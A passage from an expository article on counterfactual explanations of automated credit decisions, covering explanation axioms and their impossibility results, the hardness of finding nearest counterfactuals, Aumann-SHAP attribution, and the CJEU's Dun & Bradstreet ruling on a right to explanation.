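|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
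| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that all cases with that decision have |
| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly these values, in any way, changes the decision |
| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case lacks |
| Strong validity | Every case with these values gets a different decision |
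| Weak validity | Putting these values into the case changes its decision |

They prove that seven combinations are impossible. Success conflicts with each of the following:

- feasibility and weak validity
- feasibility and sceptical validity
- novelty and strong validity
- non-triviality and coreness
- non-triviality, feasibility and novelty
- non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility
- non-triviality, equivalence and novelty

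Some of these conflicts are obvious. For example, putting a case's existing values back into it can't change the decision. A lender that approves only people with both a job and savings illustrates several others. It refuses people with neither, people with only a job and people with only savings. These three groups share no value, so no non-empty explanation can consist of values that all refused applicants have. Every possible value also occurs in at least one of the groups, so no non-empty explanation can consist of values that all refused applicants lack. For someone with a job but no savings, "savings" would reverse the refusal, but it fails strong validity because the lender also refuses people who have savings and no job.

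All seven combinations include Success because a method that never returned an explanation would trivially satisfy the other eight axioms. The practical choice is therefore between a method that always returns an explanation and one whose explanations have stronger guarantees.

Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of explanation from the axioms. Necessary reasons are values the case has, such that the decision would be different without them. They come in a global version, which covers a whole class of decisions, and a local one. Sufficient reasons are values that would lead to a different decision if they were present, and the loan model can illustrate all three types (assuming savings are never negative):

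- "An income of 4" is a credulous sufficient reason. It works for this applicant but not for someone with savings of 1.
- "An income of 5" is a sceptical sufficient reason, because it guarantees a loan whatever the savings.
- "An income of 4 and savings of 2" is a global sufficient reason. It also guarantees a loan, but it includes a value the applicant already has.

Nearly all existing methods produce the credulous type. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. They usually don't exist for a refusal based on a score, since changing an applicant's income "in any way" includes lowering it, which wouldn't reverse the refusal. The sceptical sufficient reason looks more useful for loans. It requires more change than this applicant needs, but it is the kind of general rule that White and d'Avila Garcez found missing.

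### How hard the nearest case is to find

Checking that an income of 4 reverses one refusal takes a single run of the model, but finding the smallest change that reverses it can be much harder. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, most of which concern features with two values, such as yes or no. For linear classifiers and single decision trees, polynomial-time algorithms exist, meaning their running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and for ensembles of trees or networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these cases unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. If a model's output never falls as a feature rises, finding one counterfactual is easy but listing all of them is hard.

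Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a change that is even close to the smallest. They consider the sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise, with $\lambda$ fixed in advance and multiplying the distance. No such algorithm can always keep this sum within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of its minimum, where $n$ is the size of the model and $p$ is any polynomial. The result holds for ReLU networks with just one hidden layer, for averages of decision trees, and for models that predict from the most similar training cases. The proofs encode a standard logic puzzle in the model, so a fast method for finding good counterfactuals would also solve the puzzle.

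These are worst-case results for two-valued inputs, and the hardness for continuous features such as income is largely unknown. Existing software uses gradients or evolutionary search, and often finds useful counterfactuals without proving that they are the nearest. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. This works for advice, because a slightly larger change still reverses the decision. It is riskier for an audit, where a search that stops early might change race unnecessarily and make the decision appear to depend on race when it doesn't.

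### Dividing credit for the change

A counterfactual that changes several features doesn't show how much each change contributed to the new score. An attribution method can show this if it compares the original input with the counterfactual instead of with an average. When income changes to 3.8 and savings to 2.4, the score rises by 2, of which income contributes 1.6 and savings 0.4.

The division is less obvious when features interact. The usual Shapley calculation splits each interaction equally among the features involved. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) instead divides it using the small-step version of the Shapley value described earlier, which approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink.

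Take the model $x_1 x_2^2 + x_3$ and let all three features go from 0 to 1. The third feature adds 1 by itself, and the product adds another 1. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together from 0 to 1, their shares of the product are

$$\int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \tfrac{1}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 2t \cdot t\, dt = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An equal split gives 1/2 each. Belahcen and Mussard call this a bias, but they treat the integrated-gradients answer as correct, which guarantees that their method does better in the comparison. There is also a case for an equal split, as there is with the workshop's bicycle frames and wheels.

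The choice occasionally affects conclusions. Belahcen and Mussard explained successful counterfactuals for 138 low-scoring applicants in a German credit dataset. For 17 of them (12.3%), the changed features ranked differently than under an equal split. For one applicant in a separate example, the total gain was 0.657, of which the checking account's share rose from 0.333 to 0.439 and credit history's share fell from 0.177 to 0.093.

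They also report that splitting an interaction equally in a heart disease model gave cholesterol a positive share (+0.0034), whereas their method gave it a negative one (−0.0044). They call cholesterol a "suppressor", meaning it reduces this interaction, not that it is unrelated to the disease. Their warning about misdirected treatment is overstated, because the whole interaction changed the model's output by only about 0.01 and neither share is cholesterol's total effect.

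Belahcen and Mussard suggest that the ranking could show a client which change to make first. But the shares apply to a path on which all the features change gradually and together. Someone who opens a checking account this month and repairs their credit history next year follows a different path. Running the model after each change would show how much that change adds when they are made in that order.

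### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and proposed counterfactuals as explanations companies could give voluntarily. But in 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the regulation gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made and why it had that result.

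The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose as "meaningful information about the logic involved".

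The ruling itself requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. According to the reasoning, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement.

The Court describes a counterfactual explanation in paragraph 62, though it doesn't use the word. For profiling of this kind, it says that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. This wording permits such an explanation without requiring it, and the sentence is not part of the formal ruling. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the Court, says only that giving this information "could in particular be appropriate".

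The Court didn't specify which variations a company should report, how many, or how to measure which is nearest. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.
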